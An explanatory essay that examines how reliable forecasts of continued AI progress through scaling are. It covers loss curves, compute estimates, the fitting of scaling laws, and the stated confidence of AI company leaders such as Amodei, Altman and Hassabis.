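# How far to trust forecasts that scaling will keep making AI more capable

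## What scaling is and what a scaling forecast claims

Scaling means training a model much like its predecessors but with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the values adjusted during training). The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, expect further scaling to keep producing more capable models, though several of the people who make this forecast say they are not certain. How far an outsider should trust the forecast depends on a few separate claims that need different kinds of evidence.

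These models have improved a lot since the chatbots of 2023. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all 17 million lines of the proof as correct.

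### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so these probabilities are useless at first. To train the model, the developer runs real text through it in batches. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

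This procedure reduces a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average it over text kept out of training. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, while a loss of 2 means about 14%. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero, but nobody expects that, because even an ideal reader could not fully predict people's next words. The lowest loss that such a reader could reach is called the irreducible loss.

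Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a handy approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct it. With N parameters and D tokens:

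C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is about 300 times GPT-3's compute. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year.

Scaling up a model means increasing its number of parameters (N) and amount of training data (D) together, which takes more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing only one of the two soon brings diminishing returns. They also found that the network's shape hardly mattered, since changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

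### Where the compute goes

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and traditionally the most expensive phase of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant.

Developers therefore train the model further, in part through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually reflects human preferences when the goal is tone or helpfulness, but for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program runs.

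The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a question. This is called inference compute, and a developer can increase it by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

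The early evidence for scaling concerns pretraining. According to the same report, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from the later training phases and from inference. So a person who says in 2026 that "scaling works" could be talking about pretraining, later training or inference, and these have track records of very different lengths.

### How the idea arose

Researchers had seen the regularity in small models well before any company's future depended on it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trace it to a 2001 experiment by Banko and Brill, who used ever larger portions of a billion-word corpus to train programs to choose between easily confused words. They also cite a 2016 speech recogniser whose errors fell steadily with more training data. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was lead author on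 the paper describing it.

Hestness's team, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested this systematically. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, trained them on subsets of data that each were about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In each field the error followed a power law, meaning that every doubling of the data cut the error by the same proportion. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not change that proportion.

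The slope was much shallower than theory predicted. Theorists had mostly derived exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the team measured values between −0.07 and −0.35. A hundred times more data cuts the error by 90% at an exponent of −0.5, but by only about 28% at −0.07. Nobody could explain the measured values. The team also expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible level of error.

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Kaplan told the US Senate that he and his colleagues had also noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. For Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, the decisive moment came with GPT-2 in 2019. Given five English sentences with French translations and then a sixth in English, GPT-2 produced a French translation, though a terrible one. In the interview *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei recalled that some people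 saw only a bad translation program, while his group saw an ability that nobody had built in and that more scale would probably improve.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted formulas, now called scaling laws, that relate loss to model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Some of the trends ran smoothly across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the team expected larger models to keep performing better. They acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the curves and that the curves had to level off at some point. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks that people care about.

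OpenAI tried scaling up with GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type and used essentially the same method as GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), cites the smooth fall in loss as a reason to think a far larger model would also be better at picking up a task from a few examples. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote this one.

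After a recent doubling of model size improved results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%, some researchers concluded that growing hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA without examples, against a previous best of 68%, and 86% with examples in the prompt. The loss stayed close to its power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Other results were weaker, and GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It could also write simple Python programs, which surprised Amodei because he estimated that Python made up at most 1% of the training text.

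This counts as a success for the forecast, because the curve came before the model. But the curve predicted only loss. Brown and colleagues had argued only that gains in the abilities were plausible.

Looking back in 2025, Amodei stated the idea more boldly than the 2020 scaling paper does. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI systems get better at cognitive tasks of all kinds with more computation and more data. He added that his group had measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and had forecast that those trends would hold for models costing $100 million to $10 billion. Getting from the paper's fitted curves to Amodei's version takes several further steps.

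### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument behind the forecast runs like this:

1. **Loss keeps falling as compute grows.** The curve has to continue at scales where nobody has yet trained a model. Scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
2. **Lower loss brings new capabilities.** A capability is a kind of task that a model can do reliably enough to matter, and no customer pays for a lower loss as such. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that average loss can fall smoothly while scores on individual tasks rise, stall or even drop.
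3. **The pattern survives changes of training method.** Pretraining supplied the original curves, and developers now put a good deal of their effort into RL and inference.
4. **The inputs keep growing.** Somebody has to go on supplying chips, electricity, data and money at something like the recent pace.

The first three premises make up a conditional forecast that if compute grows this much, models will improve this much. Adding the fourth, with a date, gives an unconditional forecast that models will improve this much by then. Amodei has made both kinds. In the 2023 interview with Midha, he predicted a huge increase in capabilities if the scaling laws continued, which made his forecast conditional on the first premise. At the CFR event, he said that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, and put his credence (his degree of belief, stated as a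 probability) at perhaps 70 or 80%.

If investors lose patience and compute stops growing, the unconditional forecast is wrong, while the conditional one goes untested. The two can also have very different probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which skilled generalist forecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. A reader who sees only the 18% would think the forecasters considered such rapid progress more than twice as likely as they did.

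### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the whole

Suppose that someone has a credence of 90% in each of the four premises. Suppose also that the premises are independent, so that learning whether one of them holds would not change the credence in the others. The chance that all four hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. This person is quite sure of every step and should still expect the argument to break somewhere about one time in three.

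But the premises are almost certainly not independent. Investors pay for larger training runs because they expect better models and, eventually, revenue, so the fourth premise, continued growth of inputs, is more likely to hold if the first three do. The correct calculation multiplies the credence in the first premise by the credence in the second given the first, then by the credence in the third given both, and so on. If the credence in the fourth premise rises from 90% to, say, 97% given the other three, the product rises to about 71%.

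If four premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if no two premises ever fail together, because the four 10% risks then add up, and 90% if the premises are always either all true or all false. Readers therefore can't work out the overall probability from a forecaster's number for each premise unless the forecaster also says how the premises depend on one another.

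The chance that the whole argument is correct is also a lower bound on the chance that AI keeps improving, since models might get better by another route. In his Senate statement, Kaplan named improved algorithms, data and computation as ingredients of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute two to six times as effective each year. At that rate, a developer whose compute had stopped growing could still train better models for a while.

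Finally, each premise can hold to different degrees. Loss might keep falling over the next tenfold increase in compute but stall before a thousandfold increase, so a 90% credence that it will keep falling means little unless the forecaster says how large an increase they mean.

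## What leaders believe and how sure they say they are

Leaders of AI companies rarely go into that much detail. In a November 2024 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, for example, Dario Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain that they would (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

People who are certain of a claim give it a probability of 100%, so no evidence could change their minds, while people who are confident give it a high probability short of that. Anyone who gives a claim more than a 50% chance can expect to gain, on average, by betting on it at even odds. So a person who gives scaling a 55% chance and a person who gives it 99% could both truthfully say what Amodei said, though the first thinks it has a 45% chance of failing.

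The interview also left its audiences with different impressions. When Fridman asked for a date for human-level AI, Amodei said he was "not at all confident" and predicted that people would cut that remark and keep only the date. He then said that extrapolating by eye suggests 2026 or 2027, but he listed several things that could derail this, said he did not fully believe the extrapolation, and called a mild delay the most likely outcome. The podcast's opening trailer includes the dates, but the only doubt it includes is a remark that there are still worlds where it doesn't happen in 100 years. Bloomberg, by contrast, used the "not certain" line in a story about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic struggling to build more advanced models. According to an excerpt posted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic had declined to comment and referred the reporters to the podcast.

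### Which claim they mean

Leaders' statements about scaling concern at least four claims: that it will bring any further gains, that the gains will reach powerful AI, that this will happen by a certain date, and that it will happen in a certain way, for example with today's training methods alone. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI (artificial general intelligence), and uses it to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

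Each of the first three claims implies the one before it, so a person should never be more confident in a later one than in an earlier one. For example, a person can't consistently think powerful AI is more likely to arrive by 2029 than to arrive at all.

Amodei was already sure of the first claim in 2023, although he could not explain why it was true. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the success of scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" and that the scaling laws were very unlikely to just stop. He treated running out of data or computing power as a separate, practical problem, and would have bet against that too.

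Amodei told Fridman he had a strong instinct that scaling would not hit a ceiling below human level. People can understand the patterns in question, so he thought models should get at least that far. He expected the room for improvement above human level to vary by field. Biology seemed to have plenty, because each researcher understands only a small part of it. For problems such as conflicts between people, he thought the ceiling might be close to what humans already manage.

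### Amodei's numbers

Amodei was more exact in February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance. He was now 90% confident that powerful AI would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch that it would take only one to three years, but called that "more like a 50/50 thing".

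Amodei assigned half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. He assigned the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery, where reinforcement learning has no automatic check to rely on. He said that models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to these harder-to-check ones, so he was "almost certain" that they would learn to do them. If they don't, he expects models that can do all the checkable tasks but only some of the rest.

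The two halves of his breakdown leave out some possibilities he had raised with Fridman 15 months earlier. He said then that models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands, and that developers might need a new architecture to restart progress. He also allowed that even computing clusters costing $100 billion might be too small. Perhaps he thinks ten years is enough time to get around any such obstacle. Still, an unexplained plateau is the most direct way for a scaling forecast to fail, and he gives it no separate probability.

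The 90% also changed in the course of the conversation. Later on, Amodei described his view that it would all happen within ten years as a strong one, "99%, 95%". Going from 90% to 99% may sound like a small step, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. It also affects how much he should change his mind if his hunch about the next three years turns out wrong. With 50% for the first three years and 90% for all ten, the chance that powerful AI still arrives in the remaining seven years, given that it missed the first three, is

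(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

If three years pass without powerful AI, and he learns nothing else from that, his ten-year credence should drop from 90% to 80%, or from 99% to 98%. In either case, he could be wrong about the headline date and still be quite sure that powerful AI will arrive within the ten years.

It's hard to tell from these numbers whether he has become more confident about the date. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he gave a 70 or 80% chance of Nobel-level models by 2029. He gave only about 50% for the three years from February 2026, which also end in 2029. The two descriptions of the AI differ a little, which could explain part of the drop. The pace of progress doesn't easily explain it, because he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In the same interview he also claimed "very high conviction" that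 powerful AI would arrive "within a few years", which fits with the 50% only if "a few" means noticeably more than three. He came up with these numbers while talking, so a difference of 20 points between two of them may mean very little.

The 50% for 2019 is even weaker evidence, because Amodei recalled it seven years later, so it is little guide to how sure he was then. When Fridman asked about the same period, Amodei said that he had really become convinced at some point between 2014 and 2017. The two statements could both be true, since he could have been convinced that scaling would improve models on a wide range of tasks and still have seen only a 50% chance that they would reach expert level.

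He was less sure how soon powerful AI would change the economy. He told Patel that once it exists, trillions of dollars in revenue might follow after one or two years, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long.

### Anthropic's statement of 2023

Three years earlier, his company had written more cautiously. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists five things that had looked in 2019 like possible "walls" for AI progress: multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer of learning between tasks, and long-term memory. AI had since overcome several of them, and the company gave multimodality and logical reasoning as examples. Most of its people had therefore become more convinced that rapid progress would continue.

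Amodei made the same argument to Fridman. He said people had kept naming reasons why scaling would fail, and each time developers either worked around the problem or solved it by scaling further. He granted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would resemble the last ten. The argument has some force, since anyone who expected these obstacles to stop progress would have been wrong repeatedly. But Anthropic published its list in 2023, when it already knew which obstacles had been overcome. A list from 2019 would be better evidence, because nobody could have chosen the obstacles already knowing which ones would be overcome.

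The company was much less sure of the picture as a whole, in which AI might soon be able to do most knowledge work and have effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It called this picture "more likely than not", which only means a probability above 50%. It added that the picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that its work on AI might have biased it. It also pointed out that almost everyone who has thought their own work might be among the biggest developments in history has been wrong. It was slightly more confident that AI would keep improving, saying that progress "might slow or halt" but would probably go on.

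### Altman and Hassabis

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sounds surest about the direction of progress. On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). But he also said that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

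A longer Chinese version of the interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), shows more clearly how these two statements fit together. Altman expects coming models to invent things that people could not previously imagine, perhaps including nanorobots and space elevators. He considers this trend very certain but finds the order of the inventions hard to predict. He also thinks people's intuitions about what models can and can't do are mostly wrong. A year earlier, he would have insisted that no computer could ever prove a system unbreakable regardless of the attacker's computing power. After working with OpenAI's latest internal models, he no longer takes a position on such questions.

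He is unsure about 2029 because he thinks progress could be faster than he can imagine, not because he expects a slowdown. Treating every leader's hedge as disagreement with the forecast would therefore misclassify his.

Some of his other statements from 2026 concern OpenAI's next models more than long-run scaling. In September, Axios (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He was presumably describing models that the company had already built or was building, so he could know a lot about them without knowing whether the trend would last another five years. He added that progress on safety would probably determine the pace from then on. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he called AGI very close in July but also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models.

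虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that Altman admitted a mistake in August. He had expected GPT-4 to shake up the software industry soon after its release in 2023, but three years later he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He said that even he, with access to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, still clicked through his email, copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists much as he had for 20 years. He was wrong about how quickly people would use AI, so the mistake counts against his economic forecasts more than against his view of what models will be able to do.

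Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, talks mainly about dates. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) follows his forecasts through the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, with an error of at most one year. By October he said two to three years, and that he kept moving the date closer. In those four months, the far end of his range moved 20 months closer, from June 2031 to October 2029. He gave no probability for the new range. He said he saw hard problems ahead but none that looked insurmountable.

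| Claim | Who and when | Stated confidence | Stated reason for doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling keeps bringing gains | Amodei, November 2024 | Would bet on it, but not certain | Only past experience supports it; data could run out, or gains could stop for unknown reasons | Fridman |
| Much more capable models are coming soon | Altman, September 2026 | Asks people to take his word for it | Safety work may set the pace | Axios |
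| Rapid progress has very large effects, perhaps within a decade | Anthropic, March 2023 | "More likely than not" | Progress might slow or halt; the company may be biased | Anthropic |
| Powerful AI arrives within ten years | Amodei, February 2026 | 90%, later "99%, 95%" | War or company turmoil; tasks that are hard to verify | Patel |
| Powerful AI arrives within one to three years | Amodei, February 2026 | About 50% | Timing is very hard to tell | Patel |
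| AGI arrives within two to three years | Hassabis, October 2026 | No number | Hard problems remain, though none looks insurmountable | 澎湃新闻 |
| AI invents things once thought impossible | Altman, December 2026 | Very certain of the trend | The order is hard to predict, and so is the year 2029 | 凤凰网 |

### Where they really disagree

Amodei and Hassabis now give similar dates, but they disagree somewhat about how AI will get there. Amodei told Patel that today's methods (pretraining, reinforcement learning and a finished model's ability to learn from what it is given) "may just be enough" for powerful AI. He was not sure, and thought there might be gaps. One possible gap is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as an employee does. He gave it a good chance of arriving within a year or two, but thought AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without it.

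Hassabis seems to think more is missing. 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him that appeared in June, opens with remarks that AI's next hurdle is asking its own questions, and that giving a model more text to read at once will not produce lasting intelligence. According to the account, that also requires AI agents to have memory and ways to consolidate what they learn and avoid forgetting it. Anthropic also listed long-term memory as a possible wall. If it needs a new idea, Amodei could be wrong about the method even if Hassabis is right about the date.

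Amodei thinks that clever techniques matter much less than raw computing power and data, and he cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, as making a similar case. But Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, described him as unconvinced by language models. In Patel's paraphrase, which he was not sure Sutton would accept, a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel. On this argument, developers are "scaling the wrong thing".

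This objection concerns whether scaling today's models is enough, and leaves open whether scaling improves them. A model that has practised in an Excel environment may well be good at Excel. Amodei granted that models need far more text than any person ever sees and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it probably didn't matter. Better test scores alone won't settle the dispute, since both men can expect them. It would help more to know whether models become good at kinds of work that nobody built a practice environment for.

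Patel disagreed with Amodei mostly about when AGI would arrive. He thought nobody still doubted that it would come this century, and asked why Amodei expected it in one year rather than ten. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 may sound sceptical next to Amodei but still agree with his 90% estimate.

Altman and Amodei also describe the arrival of advanced AI differently, though their views may be closer than their words suggest. Amodei expects steep but smooth growth, which he calls a "soft takeoff". In a 2024 conversation with Fridman, he rejected the idea that AI would fill the world with every possible invention within days, citing the laws of physics and the time it takes to run experiments and build hardware. Altman's talk of a singularity suggests something more abrupt, but he too said that progress in biology and medicine might slow once it depended on physical experiments, and that experts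 disagreed about how much.

### Three kinds of hedge

Some hedges reflect doubt about the world. Amodei, for example, allows 5% for outside shocks and another 5% for tasks that are hard to verify. Other people can watch for both problems. If models trained on mathematics and code also write excellent novels, the second 5% should shrink.

Other hedges express doubt about the method of forecasting. When Amodei told Fridman that his dates came from "totally unscientific" eyeballing of a curve, he was questioning whether the curve was a good guide in the first place. Anthropic did something similar when it allowed for its own bias. This kind of doubt should pull a forecast towards whatever the forecaster would believe without the method. Say that extrapolation gives a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, that the forecaster gives extrapolation an 80% chance of being a sound guide, and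 that they would otherwise have put the chance at 50%. Their overall credence should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

or 82%. So it makes a difference whether a leader's 90% already includes the chance that the whole approach is wrong. Amodei's two halves add up to the full missing 10% without any share for that, which suggests that it does not.

Altman argues that people have poor intuitions about AI, so it may do much more than they expect. AI's mathematical results in 2026, which he says almost nobody predicted at the start of the year, support him. But his own intuition led him to overestimate AI's effect on the software industry after GPT-4. If intuitions about AI are as poor as he thinks, some of the inventions he considers nearly certain may take far longer than he expects.

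A third kind of hedge is so vague that no outcome could count against it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made one forecast that could prove wrong and another that is hedged this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the loss reached in pretraining is key to understanding how AI advances. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and writes that "we should expect further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. That forecast will be wrong if OpenAI trains a model with a loss of 0.69 and it can do little that is new, although people could still argue about what counts as transformative. He also writes that "we could conceivably see" another avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon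 as 2027, a statement that would remain true even if no avalanche ever came.

The singularity has the same problem because, as Sanders points out, it has no agreed threshold or date. Amodei's forecast is better because there is a test it could fail, though a crude one. He told Patel that if a country of geniuses in a datacenter existed, everyone in Washington would know it, and that it clearly did not exist yet.

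Amodei's claim about the trend itself is harder to test. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the public's changing moods there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities. Glenn Lockwood quotes the passage in his notes and comments that scaling laws have now become jagged close up and smooth from a distance. He compares this to how people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about the steady growth of computing power, so that it still appears to hold. Amodei may well be right that the short stalls so far were noise. But anyone who can call every stall noise can't be proved wrong unless they say beforehand how long a stall would have to last to change their mind.

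## Whether the loss curve can be extrapolated

The first premise of the forecast is that loss keeps falling as compute grows. Researchers can test this directly because they have a formula relating loss to compute. They fit the formula to small models, use it to predict the loss of a large one, and then train the large one to measure the error.

### The formula

The simplest scaling law for compute is

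L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The second term is the excess loss, which more compute can still reduce. A sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers can't observe E, A or α directly, so they train a series of small models, known as a ladder, and find the values that best fit the measured losses.

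If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, a cut of about 29%. That is a little less than three times 11%, because each tenfold step removes 11% of a smaller remainder.

Suppose the estimated exponent is off by 10%. If α is really 0.045, a tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 10% and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 27%. If α is 0.055, the cuts are about 12% and 32%. The gap between the two cases grows from 2 percentage points to 5.

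A small error in the exponent α causes a large error in the estimate of compute. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. At α = 0.05 this is about a million times as much. At 0.055 it is about 300,000 times, and at 0.045 nearly 5 million. So an error of 10% in either direction leaves a sixteenfold range in the compute required. Zhao and Ren also plot the error band for a set of invented runs. The band widens as the curve is extrapolated further, even though they assume that the power law is correct and that they know the floor exactly, which in practice nobody does.

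### Two floors, one set of data

The next table shows two fits to the same imaginary ladder of training runs. The first has a floor of 1.0, A = 2.0 and α = 0.05, and the second has a floor of 1.5, A = 1.5 and α = 0.07. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run's compute.

| Compute | Loss if the floor is 1.0 | Loss if the floor is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
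| 1,000 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.71 | 1.85 |

A researcher whose largest run used 1,000 times the compute of the smallest could not tell these two fits apart without measuring the loss to three decimal places, and random differences between training runs could easily hide a gap that small. But reaching a loss of 1.8 would take about a hundred times as much compute under the second fit as under the first. Reaching 1.5 would take about a trillion times the compute of the smallest run under the first fit, and would be impossible with any amount of compute under the second.

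Real ladders have the same problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four from published work, including one for Meta's Llama 3 models, fitted each in the usual way, and then looked for other parameter values that matched the measured losses at least as well. When the fits were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting procedure often stops well short of the best fit. But a perfect search would not solve the problem. On synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75.

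The main obstacle to extrapolating the loss curve seems to be estimating its floor, the loss at which it levels off. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent estimates of a scaling law, each based on 128 runs of very small models (4 to 34 million parameters). Extrapolations from these models were accurate over one order of magnitude. Further out, the difference between two curves comes down to their estimates of the floor, which varied wildly. Those estimates become reliable only once the curve has started to flatten, but forecasters want them well before then.

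### What "exponential" can mean

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Taken literally, this is wrong. If capability grew exponentially with compute, every extra unit of compute would multiply it by the same factor, so the last chip in a datacenter would add far more than the first. The formula gives the opposite. With α = 0.05, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 cuts the excess loss by 11%. The next 11% takes another 90 units, and the one after that takes another 900. Returns like these are roughly logarithmic, meaning that equal gains require equal multiplications of compute. (The law also concerns loss, and getting from there to cognitive capabilities takes the second premise.)

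Amodei had described the returns correctly four months earlier, when Patel asked him why AI companies would not put more than half of their compute into training if progress was so fast. Amodei cited the "log returns to scale". In his made-up example, a company that already spends $50 billion a year on training gets much less per dollar from the next $20 billion, and might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also said that, on many kinds of task, the improvement in Anthropic's models is "log-linear" in how long they are trained with reinforcement learning.

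The June sentence makes more sense with time on the horizontal axis. Amodei told Patel that the industry's computing capacity was growing about threefold a year. If training compute grows at that rate, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a score that rises with the logarithm of compute goes up in a straight line. The excess loss falls by about 5% a year, which is also exponential, but it is a decay, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

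For a capability to grow exponentially over time, it would have to grow as a power of compute, for example if every tenfold increase in compute doubled the length of the tasks a model could finish. Some capabilities may well behave like this on some scale. But someone has to show it separately for each one, because it does not follow from a scaling law for loss.

The input, by contrast, has grown exponentially, and steady progress depends on that growth. If a developer started with one unit of compute and added one more every year, the first addition would double its compute and cut the excess loss by 3.4%. The tenth would take it from 10 units to 11 and cut the excess loss by less than 0.5%. Progress would slow sharply even though the curve still held. A forecast of steady gains therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that compute, data and money keep growing.

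### Forecasts that researchers have checked

Fitted curves can diverge widely beyond the data. To find out whether they usually do, we need cases where someone extrapolated a curve and then trained the larger model.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran one of the largest public tests. Their team, led from the Chinese company StepFun, trained about 1,000 language models, which took some 3 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. They compared two formulas. The older one comes from a 2022 DeepMind study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, and gives parameters (N) and training tokens (D) a term each:

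L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the Chinchilla formula, more data helps at the same rate whatever the size of the model. Li and colleagues found that the rate changes with model size, so their formula, Farseer, lets the data exponent vary with it. They fitted both formulas to a grid of smaller runs, then predicted the loss of six runs outside the grid. Farseer's predictions were off by 0.50% on average, and the Chinchilla formula's by 2.68%. The hardest target was a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the largest scale in the fit, and Farseer's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47%.

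So the loss did continue smoothly, and the older formula still missed it by five times as much. Li and colleagues argue that a formula with a single rate for data describes an average-sized model, so it does worse for much larger or smaller ones. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) used 404 of the Farseer team's configurations to test another way of linking model size and data, which raises the sum of the two terms to a further power. However, an accurate forecast at this range is little evidence of where the loss will level off, because the two imaginary fits above differ by only about 1% at 10,000 units of compute, ten times beyond their data.

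The longest test comes from Will Held and the Marin community, a project that trains language models in public. They trained a series of increasingly large models, called Delphi, using one fixed recipe to choose the model size, amount of data and training settings for each compute budget. They registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. That model had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP. According to the project's page for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, from a fit that used 300 times less compute. Registering the forecast in advance ruled out trying several formulas and reporting the one that worked.

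The same ladder can also produce poor forecasts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the fit from compute to loss became inaccurate when enough of the Delphi models were left out. On four ladders, including Delphi's, Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed widely. The Marin team chose well among these fits, and tuning every run by the same recipe probably helped a lot. Forecasts from ladders with less consistent runs are likely to be worse.

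Forecasts of a large run's loss can improve a lot when they include a few measurements from the run itself. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) forecast losses by giving records of earlier training runs to TabPFN, a ready-made model for predicting values in tables. On seven larger Delphi runs, adding the first 20% of each run to those records cut the average error on the rest by 56%. They also forecast a run still in progress, Marin's Hero Run, which is training a model with about 535 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for any one token. They froze their forecast on 25 August 2026, with less than 4% of the training done. Over the 14 new measurements available by late September, it was off by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law, which relied only on four smaller runs. When Li and Liu's method also used only the smaller runs, its error was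 0.079, so nearly all of its advantage came from seeing the first few points of the Hero Run. The measurements so far cover only the first 15% of training, so either forecast could still be wrong about the final loss.

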